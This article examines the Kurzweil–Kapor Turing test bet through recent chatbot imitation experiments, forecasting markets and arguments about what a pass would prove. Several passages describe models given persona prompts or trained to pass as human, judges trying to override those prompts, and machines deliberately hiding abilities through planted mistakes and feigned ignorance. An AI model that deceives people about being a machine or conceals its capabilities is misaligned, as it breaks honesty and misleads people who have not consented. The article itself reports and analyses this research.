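Rahimov and colleagues ran their own experiment to test whether judges identify the machine more accurately under better conditions. Participants had to pass a short quiz on the instructions, and both the judge and the human candidate earned a 50-cent bonus if the judge was right. In five-minute games with two candidates, judges identified the machine in 27 of 29 games without a persona prompt and 22 of 31 with one. In a simpler version, with two minutes, one candidate and no bonus, they identified it in 28 of 41 games without the prompt and 18 of 41 with it. The conditions clearly mattered, but the researchers changed too many at once to show which mattered most. The machine was a tiny model, Llama 3.2 1B, with about one four-hundredth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as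 the LLaMa in San Diego. Its failure is weak evidence of how a leading model would do under the same conditions.

The longest games with a recent model took place in Finland in May 2026. Segersven and Henttonen (2026, *Cultural Competence in Context*) expected GPT-5.2 to fail in Finnish, partly because models have been trained on much less Finnish than English, and registered that prediction in advance. They asked the model to write its own persona prompt and told it to match the length of the human's answers. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided, so the model passed.

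The games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, compared with the bet's two hours, but each judge asked only about five questions on average, and the participants were answering another judge's questions at the same time. The sample is also small. With 33 decided verdicts, the judges' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 68 per cent.

The Finnish judges often treated colloquial Finnish as proof that they were talking to a human. Of the 23 judgements that explicitly relied on it, two were right and 15 were wrong. Judges who probed for known weaknesses of language models did better. Bergen had said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that models could appear human but were perhaps less able to work out what that would take. The prompt GPT-5.2 wrote for the test worked, so it seems to have been able to work this out well enough, at least when asked.

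None of these studies used judges who specialised in catching chatbots. In San Diego, people who said they knew more about language models, or who used chatbots more often, were no better at spotting them, but neither amounts to professional expertise. Jones and Bergen suggest testing experts in AI or psychology, and running games of an hour or more. There is some evidence that other kinds of specialist knowledge help. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers in which the model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Kapor's questions about experience may therefore work better when the judge has had the experience in question.

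Knowing the person a machine imitates may help judges less than expected. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) used ten years of messages from one of the researchers to build a system that impersonated that person. They tested it on 20 of the person's friends and colleagues in chats of up to ten minutes. The judges picked the real person over the system in 13 of 20 rounds. When the system competed against a friend who was also pretending to be the researcher, the judges picked the system in seven of ten rounds. Both results are consistent with guessing. The rules also made the system harder to detect, because the researchers set a topic for each chat, partly to prevent questions such as what birthday present the judge had given the researcher. In the bet, the judges must not know the human foils, so the computer can invent a person whose details nobody can check.

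### How the tests compare with the bet

| | The bet | Goostman, 2014 | San Diego, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview length | 2 hours per candidate | 5 minutes, shared by two candidates | 5 or 15 minutes, shared by two candidates |
| Judges | 3 per trial, chosen by the committee | 30 | Undergraduates and paid online participants, one per game |
| Foils | 3 per trial | 1 per session | 1 per game, a fellow participant |
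| To pass | At least 2 of 3 judges declare the computer human, and its median rank equals or beats those of at least 2 foils | Judges mistake it for a human more than 30% of the time | Judges pick it as the human not significantly less than half the time |

The San Diego result does not mean that each judge in the bet would have a 73 per cent chance of declaring the computer human. The San Diego judges had to pick one of two candidates, so a judge who found neither convincing still had to call one of them human. Applying the 73 per cent figure to the bet anyway, and assuming that its three judges decide independently, would give a probability of 3(0.73)² − 2(0.73)³, or about 82 per cent, that at least two of them declare the computer human.

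In the San Diego test, the machine wins when it seems more human to the judge than the person does. Under the bet's separate verdicts, the judge declares the computer human when it seems human enough to meet the judge's own standard. A 73 per cent win rate does not measure that standard, and judges can be strict. In an earlier San Diego test with one candidate at a time, judges recognised real people as human only 67 per cent of the time, according to Temtsin and colleagues.

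How often a judge accepts the machine as human depends heavily on how strict the judge is. If judges' impressions of the machine and of people follow bell curves of the same width, a 73 per cent win rate puts the machine's average 0.87 standard deviations above the human average. A judge who accepts 67 per cent of real people as human would then accept the machine 90 per cent of the time, while a very suspicious judge who accepts only 20 per cent of real people would accept it 51 per cent of the time. The committee could remove the uncertainty about strictness by telling judges that exactly one candidate is a machine, but the judges would then be looking for the least human of four candidates, which is still a different task from choosing between two.

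The win rate is more relevant to the Rank Order Test, since ranking the computer above a foil is much like choosing it over one. If the computer beat each of the three foils 73 per cent of the time, it would beat 2.19 of them on average and have an average rank of about 3.2 out of 4. GPT-5's 59 per cent win rate in the 15-minute games would give an average rank of about 2.8, compared with 2.5 for a perfect mimic. Even in those games, a judge had only about seven and a half minutes for each candidate, a sixteenth of the time the bet allows.

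## Where the bet stands: the bettors, the forecasts and the test still to be held

No computer has yet taken the bet's own test. There is no sign that anyone has called a session or that either man has conceded. In April 2026, the register entry by Kapor and Kurzweil still showed the outcome as undecided. If nobody calls an early session, the first attempt will come in 2029.

Kapor does not seem to have commented publicly on the bet since 2022. Kurzweil has discussed it several times and still predicts 2029, but his account of what machines still lack has changed a good deal.

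### Kurzweil on the missing pieces

In 2022, Kurzweil told the podcaster Lex Fridman, in a conversation transcribed as *Ray Kurzweil*, that a valid Turing test lasts for hours and needs a judge who is fairly sophisticated about what computers can and can't do. He thought even an average engineer might miss things. He said a machine might need days or weeks to be really convincing, far longer than he and Kapor had agreed. He expected a large language model to pass in 2029, but said it would have to improve on the models of the time, which had trouble with chains of reasoning. His example was a model that could work out how many legs ten elephants have but didn't seem to understand the same question about eleven.

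Leading models now answer such questions easily, but by 2024 Kurzweil saw other gaps. The lawyer Ralph Losey, reviewing *The Singularity Is Nearer* in *Ray Kurzweil's New Book* (2024), picks out three that Kurzweil expected developers to close by 2029: memory for earlier parts of a conversation, common sense, and social interaction, including humour and tone of voice. The memory gap hardly matters for the bet, because two people who each typed 40 words a minute for two hours without a break would produce only 9,600 words between them, and the leading models of 2024 could already process far more than that at once. Tone of voice doesn't matter in a text chat, but humour does.

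In a March 2025 interview, reproduced in TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 851 Transcript* (2025), he mentioned another gap, saying that a machine has to be very good at having a consistent personality. So within three years his main worry had moved from reasoning to playing a character. That is closer to what the bet measures, and a judge has more chances to catch a character contradicting itself in two hours than in five minutes.

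Kurzweil also returned to his 2005 prediction of a period of disputed claims. He now thought the period had begun, would last about five years and would end in general agreement by 2029.

That forecast is about public opinion, which does not decide the bet. If everybody agreed in 2029 that machines could pass the test, but the one computer in the final session failed, Kapor would win. Public agreement could still help Kurzweil if it persuaded Kapor to concede.

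Kurzweil told the radio programme Science Friday in *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024) that he saw no reason to change the 2029 date, although a pass would probably come sooner. In September 2026, the Hungarian news site ma.hu reported in *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026) that he still stood by his forecast of around 2029. His remarks in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), published that November, are about people merging with machines. He says that people have already put language and purpose inside a machine, and that this is a way of expanding who we are.

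### The odds

In 2022, Kurzweil cited forecasts as evidence that AI experts had come to agree with him. The expected date for a machine to pass the test had moved from 2042 to 2030 in about a year. But the figures apparently came from Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions, so they reflect the opinions of amateurs as well as experts.

Barnett (2020) posted a question about this bet on Metaculus, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and 525 users had answered it by the end of October 2025. The most recent figure from Manifold, where people trade predictions with play money, is from June 2026, when *Manifold Creator*, a listing of markets by Daniel Reeves, showed 985 traders in a similar market. The table also includes two prices from Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*, a market on who will supply the first computer to pass, and the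 odds from Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*

| Question | Site | Date | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will an AI complete the bet's test before 2030? | Metaculus | October 2025 | 85% |
| The same question | Manifold | November 2025 | 55% |
| Will AI pass the bet's version of the test by the end of 2029? | Manifold | November 2025 | 52% |
| The same question | Manifold | June 2026 | 54% |
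| Will the Long Now Foundation announce that Kurzweil won? | Manifold | July 2025 | 60% |

The two sites were 30 percentage points apart on the same question at about the same time, so the wording can't explain the gap. Part of it may come from the long wait for a payout on Manifold. A trader who believed the Metaculus figure could have bought at 55 per cent and expected a return of about 55 per cent, but only after four years. Many traders would probably prefer a market that pays out next month, which leaves fewer people to correct the price.

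The 85 per cent forecast also looks high given the bet's scoring. Even a perfect mimic of a human would pass only about 56 per cent of trials. In a session of three independent trials, it would have a 92 per cent chance of winning if one pass is enough and a 59 per cent chance if it must pass a majority. To justify 85 per cent, a forecaster who expected one session would have to be about 93 per cent sure that a perfect mimic would take part, even if one pass is enough. A forecaster could still defend the figure by expecting several sessions, a machine that seems more human than the foils, or a concession from Kapor.

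Metaculus users were less confident about a harder version of the test. In October 2025, 175 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) gave a median date of 10 May 2029. That implies at least a 50% chance of an AI passing by then, and presumably slightly more by the end of the year. Perhaps forecasters thought the bet's committee might choose less expert judges, or the two questions attracted different people.

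All of these questions require somebody to hold a test. On Manifold's *AGI When?*, traders instead bet on the year in which an AI capable of passing a high-quality, adversarial Turing test first exists. One trader added up the market's probabilities for 2025 to 2029 and got 62 per cent. Even if a capable machine exists in 2029, Kurzweil could lose because nobody entered it in a test or because it was unlucky in its session. He could also win without any test if Kapor conceded.

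### Getting a machine to take the test

Developers generally train commercial models to say they are AI when someone sincerely asks. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten points out that a sufficiently honest AI, however intelligent, would immediately fail a Turing test by admitting to being a computer.

Some traders on Manifold therefore expect Kapor to win on a strict reading of the rules. One argued that no one will ever train an AI to lie to the extent required, so Kurzweil should lose even if machines become capable of passing. Another thought that building such a deceptive system would be neither wise nor easy, and that the bet would most likely be settled by a concession.

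Another trader pointed to GPT-4.5's success in San Diego with a persona prompt, which is a good answer to the claim that a machine won't lie. OpenAI had not built GPT-4.5 to impersonate people, but it did so when given about a page of instructions. In the Finnish experiment, GPT-5.2 even wrote its own instructions for passing as human.

A prompt might not keep the model in character for two hours, however. It is only text that the model reads before the conversation, and a judge can try to override it with other text, as a few did in San Diego. A sophisticated judge with two hours could make dozens of attempts. Further training would be more reliable because it changes the model itself. A developer could train the model on thousands of long chats between people and penalise it whenever it broke character. The developer wouldn't need a leading laboratory's cooperation, since some companies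 publish their models for anyone to download and modify. Meta had done so with the LLaMa model that also passed in San Diego.

So the trader who said that no one would ever train such a system was probably too confident, but it is unclear who would have enough reason to do it. If Kurzweil calls an early session, he has to find the computer and the money. A session of three trials takes 72 hours of judges' time and 54 hours of foils' time. At $150 an hour each, their fees would come to about $19,000, nearly as much as the original stakes, not counting the machine. An AI company could easily afford that, but it might not want to be known for building a machine that convincingly passes as human, and it may gain little from the publicity of winning a bet made in 2002.

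Kurzweil has more reason than Kapor to look for a builder, because Kapor wins if no computer passes. Kurzweil is also well placed to find one, because he was working at Google when he gave the March 2025 interview.

### Hiding what the machine can do

Even a machine that claims to be human can fail the test by performing too well. Kurzweil writes in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) that a program would fail if it could solve any mathematical problem instantly, so it will have to appear far less intelligent than it is in many areas. In the 2025 interview, he described a friend who spent four days comparing two books. A language model did the same job in 40 seconds and, in her opinion, did it better, which would show a judge that it was not human.

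Turing had thought of this in 1950. In his paper's sample exchange, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. After about 30 seconds, the interrogator gets the answer 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing explained later in the paper that a machine playing the game would deliberately make mistakes to confuse the interrogator.

A machine can easily add delays and arithmetic mistakes, but ignorance is harder to fake convincingly because what a person knows depends on their age, work and upbringing. A machine playing a retired bus driver should know how to deal with an angry passenger, but it would look suspicious if it could also explain the finer points of Roman law. It has to decide what the driver would know about every subject the judge raises, and stick to those decisions for two hours. This may be part of what Kurzweil meant when he said that machines still needed a consistent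 personality.

There is some evidence that machines can pass as human in short conversations. In the San Diego study, judges usually picked GPT-4.5 as the human over the real person, even though a candidate's ignorance helped some judges recognise the human. GPT-4.5's persona, an introverted 19-year-old, probably helped because people don't expect someone like that to be an authority on everything. A human foil with unusually wide knowledge could also help the machine, since the judge might mistake the foil for the computer.

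Traders on Manifold also discussed whether it would be fair for Kapor to win because a machine was obviously too clever to be human. One trader had heard that this would violate the spirit of the bet but disagreed, arguing that Kapor's essay is about how hard it is to imitate a person precisely and that Kapor knew being smart would not be enough. That seems right, and Kurzweil could hardly object, since he has repeatedly said that the machine must hide its abilities and has made this part of his own argument for the test.

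### What a pass would show

Kurzweil believes that an AI that validly passes the test will have mastered language and common-sense reasoning the way people have. He goes further by linking the test to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI with abilities at least as broad as a human's. In the 2025 interview, he called a pass by 2029 and AGI by 2029 the same prediction, and defined AGI as the ability to do what experts in every field can do, all at once.

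The bet can't test for expertise in everything. The judges compare the computer with three people who don't have such expertise, and a computer that displayed it would reveal itself as a machine. A pass would directly show that a machine can talk like one believable person for two hours. Kurzweil infers AGI from a pass because he expects the necessary skills to come so late that any machine with them will already far exceed the best humans in most fields.

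Events so far fit that order fairly well. AI had already mastered Go and was being used in radiology and drug discovery by the time Kurzweil wrote his 2024 book, and it has since reached expert level in mathematics, all without anyone running the bet's test. But this also makes a pass less informative, because people can test a machine's mathematics directly, without waiting for it to fool three judges. A pass would be more useful as evidence of common sense, humour and the ability to keep up a character, which are harder to measure. However, a developer could train a model specifically to impersonate people, and its success might be little evidence of what other models could do, or of how well it would do at other tasks.

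Kurzweil also told Fridman that he would believe a machine was conscious if it passed a valid test, although he did not believe the language models of 2022 were conscious. He called such a belief philosophical and unprovable, and said that we likewise take other people to be conscious because they appear to be. He expects opinion to change gradually, and a large fraction of people to believe by 2029 that such machines are conscious.

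Many philosophers don't accept that behaving like a person shows that a machine has a mind. The best-known argument for their view is John Searle's Chinese Room, from 1980. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook. People pass in questions written in Chinese, and he follows the rules for matching symbols to produce answers that a native speaker would find natural. The man passes a Turing test in Chinese without understanding the language. Searle argued that a computer also manipulates symbols according to rules, so a pass wouldn't show that it understands anything. A common reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the man and the rulebook together might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. The bet would not settle this dispute, because the judges would give the room and a real speaker of Chinese the same marks.

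A failure would prove even less than a pass. Turing accepted that a machine might fail the test because it did something that deserved to be called thinking but was very different from what a person does. This didn't trouble him, because he meant a pass to be enough to show thinking and never claimed that a thinking machine had to pass. If the computer loses in 2029 because it answers too quickly or knows too much, Kapor will win the bet, but the result will be poor evidence that machines lack human-level intelligence.

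Umang Bhatt and his co-authors want to replace the question of whether an AI can imitate, match or substitute for a human. According to *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from CHIA, a research centre at Cambridge University, they argue in the journal Science that the test's focus on human-like intelligence still shapes discussion of AGI and superintelligence, years after researchers largely abandoned the test as a formal benchmark. Their criticism applies to Kurzweil's definition of AGI as much as to the bet, since both measure a machine against people. It is still reasonable to test imitation when the worry is deception, because a machine that can pass as a person for two hours could also do so outside the test, with people who have not agreed to take part.
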